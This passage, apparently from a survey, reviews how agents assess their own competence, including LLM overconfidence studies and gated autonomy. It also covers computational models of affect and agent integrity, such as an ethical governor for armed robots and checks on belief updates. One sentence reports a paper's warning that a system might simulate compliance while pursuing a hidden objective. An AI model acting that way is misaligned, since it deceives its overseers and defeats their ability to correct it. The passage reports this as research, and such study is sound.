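*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises a study in which 255 people, recruited online, played the dispatcher. They decided whether to send the truck on each of 40 simulated deliveries. Depending on their group, they saw a report on expected outcomes, a report on solver quality, both or neither. They earned points for successful deliveries, lost many if the gang caught the truck and lost a few for cancelling.

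The reports had a strong positive effect on total score, a weaker one on trust and almost none on the time people took. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the group that saw both reports did significantly better than the others. This result is more useful evidence than the trust ratings in Winikoff's study of explanations, because participants had to make decisions that could turn out to be wrong. Any report, accurate or not, might make people think harder, so a later study included randomly generated reports. Another used a physical robot. Israelsen and colleagues describe the findings of both as similar.

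However, they have worked out how to compute only two of the five factors, expected outcomes and solver quality, and offer possible approaches for the other three. Israelsen and Ahmed note that studies of these two factors assumed the rest were ideal, as if the agent had understood its user perfectly and had a perfect model of the task.

An agent with a wrong model of the world can therefore give itself a high score. If the truck's model has the gang moving at half its real speed, most simulated runs will end in a safe arrival and the outcome score could be close to 1. Solver quality could look good too, because the trusted solver plans with the same mistaken model. Israelsen and colleagues compare this problem to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overestimate their ability.

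The factor for model validity should eventually catch such errors by testing whether the truck's recorded experiences are plausible under its model. But the truck has no records to test on its first delivery in a new network. Comparing its predictions with the results of real runs, for example with a Brier score, would also reveal the error, but only after some deliveries had failed.

Like the confidence value in the thermostat with no fifth rule, the scores can inform a person but don't affect how the truck drives. Israelsen and colleagues deliberately left out any link between the scores and the driving so they could first work on reports that people can understand and act on.

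### Learning how much autonomy to take

In a competence-aware system, the estimate controls what the agent does. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, give an agent four levels of autonomy:

- At level 0, a person takes control.
- At level 1, the agent asks for approval before acting. The person approves or refuses.
- At level 2, the agent acts while a person watches and can override it.
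- At level 3, the agent acts alone.

The agent stores an autonomy profile, which lists the levels of autonomy it may use for each action in each situation. It also stores a feedback profile, which contains estimates of how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override. It uses both profiles to plan the most efficient way to reach its goal, counting the person's help as part of the effort, and chooses a level along with each action. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) formally requires the agent to choose only levels its autonomy profile allows.

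If the agent always stayed within its first profile, it would never learn whether it could manage with less help, but letting it experiment freely could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore use what they call gated exploration. The agent may estimate that a new level would be more efficient, but a person has to agree to add that level to the profile before the agent can try it.

They tested the idea on a simulated robot that delivers packages across a campus. It has to use road crossings and open doors. Some crossings have worse visibility than others, which its model doesn't include. The doors are blue, green or red, and the meaning of each colour changes from building to building. At first, the robot may only ask for approval or hand over control at these obstacles, and it may act alone elsewhere. The next table gives the percentage of its actions at each level as it repeated one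 delivery:

| Level of autonomy | First episode | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Person watches | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot asks first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Person takes control | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

By episode 150, after about 275 pieces of feedback, the robot was using the most efficient suitable level in almost all the situations it could still encounter on that route. When the start and destination changed every time, it took about 450 episodes and 375 pieces of feedback to do the same across the whole campus. These are averages over ten simulated trials. The supervisor did no extra work to train the robot, because all the feedback came from help the robot needed anyway.

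An inspector can check the autonomy profile to see whether the robot may open a particular door alone. The planner must obey that entry, but it is less obvious what the entry measures. Basich and colleagues define competence as the optimal level of autonomy, given perfect knowledge of how the person will respond. They stress that this describes the person and the agent together, not the agent's underlying abilities. If a nervous supervisor refuses to let the robot open a door that it can open easily, its competence at that door is low by this definition. A careless supervisor who never overrides mistakes could also make a clumsy robot look competent.

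What an agent can distinguish also limits what it can learn from feedback. Basich and colleagues imagine a robot that can push doors open but can't pull them, and can't tell the two kinds apart. If a supervisor approved only the push doors, the feedback would look random to the robot. The robot would still settle on a level of autonomy, but it might be a low one. Their proof that it settles on the right level also assumes that the supervisor is consistent and that the pattern of feedback eventually stops changing.

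### Language models that predict their own success

Agents built on language models can attempt tasks that nobody has described as a Markov decision process, such as repairing a large program. Researchers usually estimate competence by giving the model the task and asking for its probability of success. The answer is easy to read, but unlike the truck's score, it doesn't come from a calculation with known steps.

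Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks and separately had them attempt each one. They turned off hidden reasoning to keep models from solving a task before giving an estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models showed an improving trend.

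The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses and by the fifth contract was accepting about half the time, so its profits rose. GPT 4.1 remained highly overconfident and roughly broke even.

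Sonnet 3.5 had been accepting too many contracts to benefit from its ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones, which hadn't improved. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were approximately rational given their stated probabilities, so the main fault was in the estimates. This also suggests that the estimates were connected to the decisions, although the researchers didn't overwrite a model's estimate to see whether its choice would change.

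*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder software problems, which typically require changes to several files. Some agents estimated, before any attempt, whether an agent built on the same model would succeed. They could read the code and its history but couldn't change or run anything. Others made estimates after seeing a finished solution.

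The table below reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Actual success rate | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after seeing the solution | Average estimate after seeing the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 73% |
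| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 61% |

Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task as harder than another. All three models' estimates were slightly better before the attempt than after seeing a solution, but with only 100 tasks the differences weren't statistically significant. The 95% intervals for the performance of GPT's and Claude's advance estimates also included chance level.

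Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible solution can make the model overconfident. On one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a solution that looked sound, the reviewing agent estimated 82%, but the solution failed. Asking several models wouldn't have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

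More recent work also finds overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small language models with a larger one on tasks that require an agent to run commands in a terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The gap between predicted and actual success was 13 percentage points for the larger model, GLM-5.2, and 22 and 38 points for two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

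An engineer can correct an estimate that is off by a constant amount, but not one that is the same for every task, like the kitchen robot's 0.6. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found such estimates in a text simulation of household chores. In one trial, a small, untrained agent that always chose its most likely next word gave a probability of exactly 0.50 before its first step on each of 64 tasks.

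That study also separates two abilities that a single AUROC can mix together. In its first few steps, the agent was fairly good at telling tasks it would usually complete from tasks it would usually fail (0.825). But across several attempts at the same task, its estimates before the first step were close to chance (0.529), as expected, since every attempt starts from the same description. Over all steps, this second figure rose to 0.651, but the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agent's own confidence did (0.750).

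Training can improve these estimates, but it may also change the ability the model is estimating. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) therefore compared each trained model's estimates with what it could do after training, and measured how much problem-solving ability it had kept. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, balanced accurate estimates and retained ability better than training the model to copy example answers. The improvement carried over to other kinds of problem they tested. They also used the estimates to decide whether a small local model should answer a question or pass it to a larger model in the cloud. An overconfident small model would keep questions it should have passed on.

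## How affect is computed and what it changes

Affect is a variable, or a small set of variables, that represents how well or badly things are going for the agent now, whereas a competence estimate predicts how well the agent will do at a task. Calling it affect does not imply that the agent does or doesn't feel anything.

Suppose the kitchen robot drops a spoon, finds the refrigerator door stuck and then loses sight of a bowl. Its working memory has an entry for each setback, but a rule that used these entries to decide when to ask for help would have to list every kind of setback the robot might meet. If each setback also lowers one shared number, the rule only has to test that number. The same number could make the robot attend to threats first, recall different facts, avoid risky actions or abandon a failing plan sooner. *The Architectural Role of Emotion in Cognitive Systems* describes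 a similar function for emotion in appraisal theory, where emotion characterises events as opportunities or threats and recruits the resources needed to respond. A single number loses detail, however, since a value of −0.6 doesn't show whether the problem is the door or the bowl.

In most models, the agent first appraises an event by evaluating it against its goals and expectations. These appraisals determine an emotion, which changes as the agent's view of the event changes. Some models also keep a mood, usually a slower-moving summary of recent emotions. Researchers often describe these states on three scales: valence (good or bad), arousal (calm or activated) and dominance (in control of the situation or at its mercy). The emotion or mood then changes how the agent processes what comes next.

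### Appraisal in OCC and EMA

Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published the OCC model in 1988. It sorts emotions by whether they respond to an event that helps or harms the agent's goals, an action that meets or violates its standards, or an object that it likes or dislikes. Fear is displeasure at a bad event that might happen, and relief follows if it doesn't. Anger combines displeasure at an event with disapproval of whoever caused it. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009), in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, note that OCC's creators didn't intend it for systems that have emotions, although programmers have since used it that way.

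*EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) presents a program that reappraises events as its interpretation of them changes. Marsella and Gratch argue that there is only one kind of appraisal, which is automatic and works on whatever the agent currently takes its situation to be. On this view, an emotion comes slowly when the agent is slow to work out what has happened. Other researchers have proposed separate fast and slow kinds of appraisal, because some emotional reactions are almost instant and others follow long thought.

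EMA's appraisals include how desirable an event is, how likely it is and who is responsible for it. Marinier and Laird, in *Toward a Comprehensive Computational Model of Emotions and Feelings*, give its rule for the intensity of an emotion:

intensity = |desirability| × likelihood

Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying an antique bowl. Breaking it has a desirability of −80, and the robot estimates a 0.5 probability of dropping it, so its fear is 80 × 0.5, or 40. If the robot tightens its grip and lowers its estimate to 0.1, its fear falls to 8, although the bowl is as valuable as before. The affect can be no better calibrated than the probability used to compute it. If the new grip doesn't help, the fear still falls to 8, although the true risk would justify 40.

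Marinier and colleagues object to multiplying appraisals to calculate an emotion's intensity, because a single zero makes the result zero. This seems right for an impossible loss, which shouldn't cause fear, but it is harder to defend when a model multiplies many appraisals. They also object that EMA's intensity is greatest when an event is certain, because they think expected events should produce weaker emotions than unexpected ones. The two positions partly address different cases, since fear concerns an event that may still happen and surprise concerns one that just has.

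### Appraisal in Soar

Marinier and colleagues built their own model in Soar. They started from Newell's account of the steps in any immediate action, such as perceiving something, attending to it, comprehending it and intending a response. Newell's account doesn't specify what information each step passes on. Appraisal theory does describe such information, so the researchers combined the two. They took 11 of the 16 appraisals in a theory by the psychologist Klaus Scherer:

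| Step | Appraisals | What they help the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive and encode | Suddenness, unpredictability and goal relevance (0 to 1); intrinsic pleasantness (−1 to 1) | Choose what to attend to |
| Comprehend | Conduciveness, control and power (−1 to 1); discrepancy from expectation (0 to 1); who or what caused the event; whether it was intentional, negligent or chance | Choose what to do |
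| Intend | Outcome probability (0 to 1) | Compare the next event with the prediction |

Conduciveness is how much an event helps or hinders the current goal. Control and power concern whether anything can be done about the event. The agent chooses which event to attend to at random, with more weight given to events with more extreme appraisals, so appraisals affect behaviour before the agent has computed an emotion.

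The emotion is the whole set of appraisals for the event the agent is attending to. Its intensity is:

I = [(1 − OP)(1 − DE) + OP × DE] × average

OP is the outcome probability and DE is the discrepancy from expectation. The average uses the absolute values of the other seven numerical appraisals, with the four that range from −1 to 1 halved.

Suppose the robot pulls the refrigerator door, predicting with probability 0.9 that it will open, and the door sticks. The discrepancy is 1, so the bracket is 0.9. If suddenness is 0.2, unpredictability 0.6, goal relevance 1, pleasantness 0, conduciveness −1, and control and power both −0.5, the average is 2.8/7, or 0.4, and the intensity is 0.36. If the robot had instead predicted with probability 0.9 that the door would stick, the discrepancy would be 0, the bracket 0.1 and the intensity only 0.04. The door is stuck in both cases, so a low intensity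 doesn't mean that nothing is wrong.

The researchers' own demonstration is an agent that presses a button when a light comes on, which should turn the light off. With the appraisals at extreme values, the agent's positive emotion jumps to 1 when the light goes off and drops to 0 as soon as it confirms that this is what it predicted, on the order of 50 milliseconds later. If the experimenter disables the button, the emotion is negative and stays at 1. (Their printed formula would give 0.83 instead of 1, because it halves conduciveness and their worked example doesn't.)

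### From mood to giving up

The agent's mood is also a set of appraisals. It starts at zero, moves 10% of the way towards the current emotion on each cycle and decays by 1%. If an emotion's conduciveness stays at −1, the mood's conduciveness is about −0.1 after one cycle and −0.6 after ten. Mood and emotion combine, one appraisal at a time, into what Marinier and colleagues call a feeling, which the agent's rules can read in working memory:

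T = the sum of sign(v) × (b^(10|v|) − 1), where v is first the mood's value and then the emotion's

feeling = sign(T) × 0.1 × log_b(|T| + 1)

The base b is e if the two values have the same sign and 1.1 if they have opposite signs, and the result is limited to between −1 and 1. If an emotion's conduciveness is −0.5, a good mood of +0.3 roughly halves it, giving a feeling of −0.26, while a bad mood of −0.3 makes it only slightly more negative, at −0.51.

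Marinier and colleagues tested the agent in five mazes, with 1,000 runs in each. The goal was 44 moves away in the first four and unreachable in the fifth. The agent avoids moves that take it further from the goal. If it has no other moves, it creates a subtask that allows a detour. During a subtask it can give up if its feeling of conduciveness is negative, and the weight on giving up grows exponentially with the feeling's intensity.

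The first two mazes needed no detours, so the agent always finished them. It sometimes gave up on the third and fourth, which it could have solved. It gave up on the impossible maze slightly sooner than on the fourth, the hardest solvable one. Negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the impossible maze.

This is evidence that affect can control persistence in a roughly sensible way. Marinier and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do the same without emotions, and they didn't compare their agent with a simpler one that, for example, counted its steps since it last made progress. Their agent always predicted a clear path. Under their formula, an agent that learned to expect dead ends would have weaker feelings about each one and be less likely to give up, although it should be more likely to.

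Labels such as "anxiety–worry" appear in the results, but the agent never uses them, so its appraisals are a better guide to what it will do. The researchers gave each feeling the nearest label in Scherer's scheme. Elation was the nearest too often because the scheme leaves many of elation's values open, so they allowed only labels whose positive or negative direction matched the feeling's conduciveness. An elated emotion and an anxious mood can also combine into a feeling nearest to "displeasure–disgust", which they call an interesting prediction but haven't investigated.

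Marinier's thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning* (2008), also uses emotion as a source of reward for learning. A maze agent with this mechanism can learn from each step it appraises as progress, without waiting for a reward at the end of 44 moves. The quality of the appraisals then matters more, because the agent will learn whatever behaviour makes them more favourable, even if it gets no closer to the goal.

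### Core affect in ACT-R

In ACT-R, researchers have put affect into memory retrieval. Larue, Hough and Juvina (2017), in *A core-affect model of decision making in simple and complex tasks*, start from the psychologist James Russell's idea of core affect, a simple state of feeling good or bad, and lethargic or energised, that comes before a person identifies any particular emotion. They add two terms, V and Ar, to the equation for a fact's activation:

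A = B + S + P + V + Ar + noise

B is the base-level activation, S the boost from related items and P the adjustment for a partial match. V is the fact's valuation, which the agent learns from the rewards that follow its use of the fact. Ar is the fact's arousal, which is the absolute value of V. Each reward updates V by the same formula ACT-R uses for a rule's utility, with R as the reward minus the number of seconds since the agent last used the fact. In the simulation described below, the learning rate α is 0.2, a reward updates only facts used in the last half-second, and arousal has twice the weight of valuation.

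In the earlier example, rice-fact had an activation of −0.80 and a 12% chance of retrieval. If a reward of 2.9 arrives 0.4 seconds after the robot uses it, R is 2.5 and V rises from 0 to 0.2 × 2.5, or 0.5. Leaving aside the boost from the use itself, valuation adds 0.5 to the activation and arousal adds 1.0, which raises the chance of retrieval to 85%. If R had been −2.5, valuation would have subtracted 0.5 and arousal would still have added 1.0, for a chance of 32%. With these settings, bad experiences make a fact easier to recall, but less so than good ones. These effects don't depend on whether the fact is true, so a false fact would get the same boost if the same reward followed its use.

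Juvina, Larue and Hough (2018), in *Modeling Valuation and Core Affect in a Cognitive Architecture*, also compute two totals that describe the agent's general mood. These add up the valuations and arousals of everything the agent could retrieve, giving more weight to memories that are easier to retrieve. If the robot had only two memories, one with a valuation of 0.5 and an 85% chance of retrieval and the other with −0.5 and 32%, the totals would be about 0.27 for valuation and 0.59 for arousal. The agent uses changes in the totals as rewards to learn values for new objects and events. An engineer can print all these numbers, but the agent's rules can't test them the way a Soar agent's rules can test a feeling, because the numbers are on the same side of ACT-R's "wall" as activation.

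To compare the mechanism with people, Larue and colleagues used experiments in which participants chose among four cars. Participants saw one good or bad attribute at a time, with either four or twelve attributes per car. The best car had 75% good attributes, two had 50% and the worst had 25%. Some participants concentrated on remembering the details and others on how they felt about each attribute. Those who concentrated on their feelings chose the best car significantly more often when there were twelve attributes. Those who concentrated on details did slightly better when there were four, but the difference was not significant.

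The simulation follows one of two strategies. In the detail condition, it stores every attribute and later counts the good ones it can retrieve for each car. In the feeling condition, it records only whether each attribute is good or bad and gives the car a matching reward. It then picks the car it can retrieve most easily. Over 50 runs, the model reproduced the human pattern, including a large advantage for the feeling strategy with twelve attributes (p < 0.001). In the detail condition with twelve attributes, it seemed to do worse than people. Larue and colleagues suggest this may be because people guess more intelligently when they have forgotten something.

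The fit shows that two added terms can account for the choices, but much of the difference between conditions comes from the strategies the modellers wrote. The detail strategy has more steps, and its facts fade while it counts. The feeling strategy stores no attributes, so by itself it can't explain why the human participants who concentrated on their feelings remembered as many details on a memory test as the other group did.

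### Needs and modulators in the Psi line

Affect starts with events in the maze agent, but with needs in the Psi theory of the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Joscha Bach turned the theory into an architecture called MicroPsi, and a later version, OpenPsi, adapted it for other AI systems. A need that falls below its target produces an urge. Together, the urges set modulators, general settings for how the agent thinks and acts, such as how much detail it considers. In this tradition, emotion words such as "concern" name characteristic configurations of needs and modulators rather than separate components.

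Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, adapt this design for agents that act mainly by talking. Such an agent has no hunger to regulate, so its needs include competence, reducing uncertainty, its relationship with the user, and staying within ethical and safety limits. The strength of each urge is:

urge = importance × φ(target − current level)

The function φ can make large gaps count disproportionately. (The paper calls the current level a "deficit", but then a larger deficit would produce a weaker urge, so the formula only makes sense if it measures how well the need is satisfied.) The agent doesn't try to maximise these levels, only to keep each one within an acceptable range. The needs and urges set six modulators:

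| Modulator | What it regulates | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | Positive or negative tone of evaluations | The balance of pleasure and pain signals from the needs |
| Arousal | Processing speed and readiness to act | The sum of the urges |
| Dominance | Approach or avoidance | Expected reward and current competence |
| Resolution level | Detail or speed | The difference between overall urge and urgency |
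| Focus | How firmly the agent keeps its goals, and how sure it must be before asserting something | The strength and urgency of the main goal |
| Exteroception | Attention to the user or to the agent's own thinking | The ratio of needs it can meet outwardly to those it can meet inwardly |

"Arousal" here rises with any unmet need, even if the agent has never received a reward, whereas in the ACT-R model it is the size of a valuation learned from past rewards. An inspector can't compare two agents' arousal without knowing how each one computes it.

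In Mikeda and Goertzel's example, a student starts a meditation session in distress. This sharply raises the pressure to care for the student, connect with them and be competent. Arousal, resolution and attention to the user go up, and the agent labels the configuration "concern". It then appraises the situation and scores possible actions in two ways. A fast method favours empathising, and a slower one that weighs several goals favours empathising and then guiding the student's breathing. The agent blends the two sets of preferences:

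preference = λ × fast preference + (1 − λ) × slow preference

Urgency and arousal raise λ, and the need for careful thought lowers it. Suppose the fast method gives "empathise" 0.7 and the combined action 0.3, while the slow method gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If λ is 0.3, the combined action scores 0.65 and "empathise" scores 0.35. If λ is 0.9, the scores are reversed. A change in arousal can therefore change what the agent does even if its goals and both sets of preferences stay the same.

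However, overwriting the label "concern" with "joy" would not change the agent's behaviour. Mikeda and Goertzel write that feelings prepare the agent for its decision, but none of their later equations takes the feeling as an input. The needs and modulators prepare the agent, and the label is only for people to read. They use "emotion" for a different variable, which the agent computes after acting by comparing how its needs changed with how it expected them to change. Emotion does affect later behaviour, because the agent learns from it.

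The paper proposes that an agent's motivation should exist as inspectable state, and not only as text the agent can produce about itself. It presents a partly formalised design rather than a complete system and reports no tests, so it doesn't show that this works in practice. It leaves open how long moods should last, and warns that a system might learn to simulate compliance while pursuing a hidden objective.

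### Adding emotion to the Common Model

These models place affect in different parts of the agent, which makes it hard to agree on one addition to the Common Model. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* began with a June 2022 workshop that produced a sketch with a single affect module. Six researchers, including the Common Model's three founders, later developed the sketch into a design with two new modules.

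An emotion module receives information about the body, what the agent perceives, the contents of working memory and the agent's appraisals. It turns these into a set of numbers, such as valence and arousal, and puts them in working memory, where the agent's rules can use them. It also affects other modules directly, for instance by changing which facts declarative memory retrieves. A metacognitive assessment module monitors the other modules and their exchanges with working memory, and produces simple appraisals such as surprise and familiarity. The agent's ordinary reasoning handles more complex appraisals, such as who caused an event.

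The proposal doesn't specify the internal workings of either module, and it leaves open whether metacognitive assessment should be a module or a set of sensors spread across the other modules. The process-state buffers that Laird and colleagues proposed a year later are closer to the second option, because each module provides information about itself and a surprise signal comes from perception.

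The researchers sent the workshop's participants two requests for comments, one of them a questionnaire, but couldn't reach consensus even within that group, so they didn't try the wider community. They call the result "a beginning of a beginning".

### A separate module or a by-product of control

Marinier and colleagues argue that appraisals are a by-product of controlling behaviour. An agent that chooses what to attend to must already judge what is relevant to its goals, and one that checks its predictions must already detect discrepancies. They contrast this with programs in which one component takes in a situation and returns an emotion. A programmer could replace that component's appraisals with another method without affecting the rest of the program.

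Their argument is convincing for the appraisals that guide attention, because without them the maze agent would have no basis for choosing where to look. It is less convincing for mood and feeling, which directly affect only the decision to give up. Soar's ordinary decision cycle didn't produce mood or feeling by itself, so the researchers had to add a mechanism called an appraisal detector to compute the current emotion. Larue and colleagues hypothesise that valuation and arousal are all an architecture needs to model how emotion and cognition interact, but they too built a new module to compute and store those values.

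The case for a separate emotion module is based largely on how emotion works in people. The 2024 proposal cites evidence that emotion affects how people store and retrieve memories, and that bodily states affect emotion. A module connected to the body and to every other module would account for these effects, but an agent without a body may have less use for one. In *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition* (2023), Conway-Smith and West list several ways researchers have modelled emotion, including as tags on memories and as states of a module like the amygdala, and conclude that how to model it is unresolved.

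The choice also affects what an inspector can learn. If appraisal is part of control, the agent's behaviour depends on it by design, but the relevant values may be spread over many rules and steps. A separate module puts them in one place, but it can still display a plausible emotion when disconnected from everything else, like the thermostat's confidence value without the fifth rule.

Both designs need accurate appraisals, which are hard to get outside simple worlds. In the mazes, the cause of every event was "nature" and the motive was always "chance", so the agent never had to work out who was responsible. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026) lists computing appraisal variables and scaling up cognitive models among the field's main difficulties. A household robot that finds a broken bowl would have to decide whether it dropped the bowl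 itself, a child knocked it over or the shelf gave way. EMA distinguishes appraisal from inference and leaves that decision to inference.

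## Integrity: keeping commitments and keeping the record sound

Designers use "integrity" for two properties of an agent. The first is that the agent keeps its commitments and follows norms, such as the laws of war. The second is that the information it has stored about itself and its situation is coherent and nobody has tampered with it. An agent can have either property without the other. A robot could break rules and still keep perfect records of doing so, and a robot that never knowingly enters an occupied bedroom will still enter one if its memory wrongly lists the room as empty.

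A BDI agent's commitment strategy determines when the agent may drop a goal. Norms restrict what an agent may do, whatever its goal. Some designs, including Springdrift (a recent agent built around a language model) and an older one for armed robots, store norms as explicit rules.

### Checking a strike before it happens

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a component called an ethical governor, which checks each lethal action before the robot carries it out. Every rule is a readable record that contains its type, its legal origin, a description in English and a logical condition. One rule forbids firing at an identified target near a cultural landmark. The governor works through three steps:

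1. It blocks the action if any prohibition applies.
2. It also blocks the action unless at least one rule of engagement requires the robot to fire.
3. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. If the damage would still be disproportionate, the robot holds fire.

In one simulation, an aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it is allowed to attack. Its controller outputs a command to fire. The governor treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocks the command and reports the reason to the human commander.

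### A guilt variable that only rises

A second component, the ethical adaptor, responds when a strike does more harm than the robot predicted. Arkin and Ulam introduced it in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). The adaptor stores a number called guilt, and Arkin and colleagues say the word refers only to this variable, not to anything the robot experiences.

After each strike, the robot estimates the casualties among civilians and friendly forces and the damage to civilian property. If the actual harm of any kind exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, guilt rises by:

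guilt added = a × (σ₁c₁ + σ₂c₂ + σ₃c₃ + σ₄c₄ + τ − θ)

The four c terms are friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target's military importance allows, and structural damage beyond what it allows. In the simulation, their weights, σ, are infinity, 1, 50 and 25, in that order. An operator supplies τ, and θ is a threshold set for each robot. The factor a is 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Criticism from operators can also raise guilt.

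The simulated robot is a helicopter with guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest. The helicopter bombs an enemy unit, having predicted no harm to civilians, but kills two and badly damages a building. With a at 0.75 and no contribution from τ or θ, the calculation is:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

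Guilt is now above the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again kills more civilians than predicted. Guilt reaches its maximum of 100 and the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance but can't fire again until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission.

The mood of the Soar agent in the mazes decays, but the helicopter's guilt can't fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes. Arkin and colleagues want the robot to become less destructive, never more, when outcomes are uncertain or worse than it expected. If guilt faded with time, the helicopter would be allowed to use its bombs again before anyone had found out why its prediction failed.

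The simulation shows that the mechanism runs as designed, but not that its settings are sensible. Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, as a proof of concept. The same strike would add 77 on a mission of low military necessity and 38.5 on one of high necessity. They also define the third term as a number of casualties, but enter the two unexpected deaths as a single misestimate. Entering 2 instead of 1 would raise the total to 95.25, almost enough to disarm the helicopter after one strike.

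### When the damage assessment is wrong

The guilt variable is only as accurate as the damage assessment it depends on. In the simulation, the helicopter detected the damaged building, but ground forces discovered the two deaths. Without their report, the strike would have added only 0.75 × 25, or 18.75, to the guilt variable.

The prediction and the assessment can also share a fault. If the helicopter's sensors can't detect people indoors, it will predict no deaths, observe no deaths and find no difference between the two. Guilt will stay at zero, and the helicopter will keep all its weapons. The design partly allows for this by accepting reports from people, but that helps only if someone is near enough to see the damage.

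The guilt variable tracks something closer to how badly the robot's predictions have failed, weighted by the consequences. It wouldn't measure harm even if the assessment were perfect. If the helicopter correctly predicted ten civilian deaths, its self-assessment would add no guilt, because the deaths wouldn't exceed the prediction. The governor would have to stop that strike beforehand.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defines "machine guilt" differently, as an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its representations so that it doesn't repeat a mistake. The adaptor takes away weapons but leaves the faulty damage predictions unchanged, so the simulated helicopter killed more civilians with its missiles. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but they hadn't built it. They tested the governor and the adaptor only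 in simulation, and Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department would use the architecture.

### Why neither the model nor its software is enough

An agent needs sound records to behave well, and these are harder to maintain when it works for days or weeks. In an agent built on a language model, the software around the model, called the harness, stores memories and goals and runs the tools. The model interprets what the harness passes to it.

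*Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) proposes a standard called agent epistemic integrity. An agent meets it if its active state stays coherent, inspectable and correctable enough for the actions the agent takes. Active state includes the agent's beliefs and how uncertain they are, what it has already done with its tools, and what it is committed to doing next.

Upgrading the model can undermine this integrity even if every stored record stays the same. If the old model gave priority to stored memories over what it had learned in training, and the new model does the reverse, the agent will act differently on identical records. Shen calls this problem "interface volatility".

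Shen argues that neither the harness nor the model can secure integrity alone. The harness can store the date and source of a belief, but how much weight they get depends on the model. However well the model weighs evidence, it can't use information that the harness leaves out. Shen's example is a stored instruction to email a vendor after confirming approval. The approval is current in one history, but in another someone has superseded it since the last session. If the harness passes on only the instruction, the model receives the same input in both cases, so it will act the same way in both and be wrong in at least one.

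This argument assumes that no single action is right in both histories, but looking up the approval again every time would be safe in either. An agent could do that for one approval, but it can't recheck hundreds of stored beliefs before each step, so it needs dates and sources to choose which ones to check. The harness could instead refuse to send the email without a current approval, much as the governor blocks a strike. It would then need information linking this email to that approval, which often only the model could supply.

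Shen therefore wants a fixed contract between the layers that stays the same when either one changes:

| | The harness supplies | The model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Content, source, time, scope, confidence and whether something has replaced it | A conclusion with its sources and uncertainty, and whether to check again |
| Tools | What each tool does, its side effects so far and whether a retry is safe | The purpose of the call, the chosen tool, what would count as success and the type of any failure |
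| Goals | Owner, constraints, conditions for validity and history of changes | Whether to continue, revise or ask a person, and what the agent now intends |

The harness would also record whether repeating an action adds to its effects and whether anyone can undo it. Sending an email twice delivers two messages, and nobody can reliably take either back. Shen's rules require firm confirmation before using a tool with these properties. Shen reports no experiments and describes testing as the next step.

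### Checking each change of belief

In systems with several agents, one agent's mistake can also become another's premise. If ten agents repeat the same forum post, an eleventh may treat them as ten independent sources. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose checking every change to a belief before the system stores it. By "belief" they mean an evidence-based commitment that guides later action, and they do not claim that language models believe things as people do.

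Each belief has a strength, an uncertainty, a trace of its evidence, a reliability score for its source and a score for how open it is to manipulation. An update goes through three stages:

1. Propose: a language model extracts a claim from the incoming message, along with the evidence for it and the change it would make.
2. Verify: the system checks identities, timestamps and signatures, and traces each source to its origin, so the ten repeated posts count as one source.
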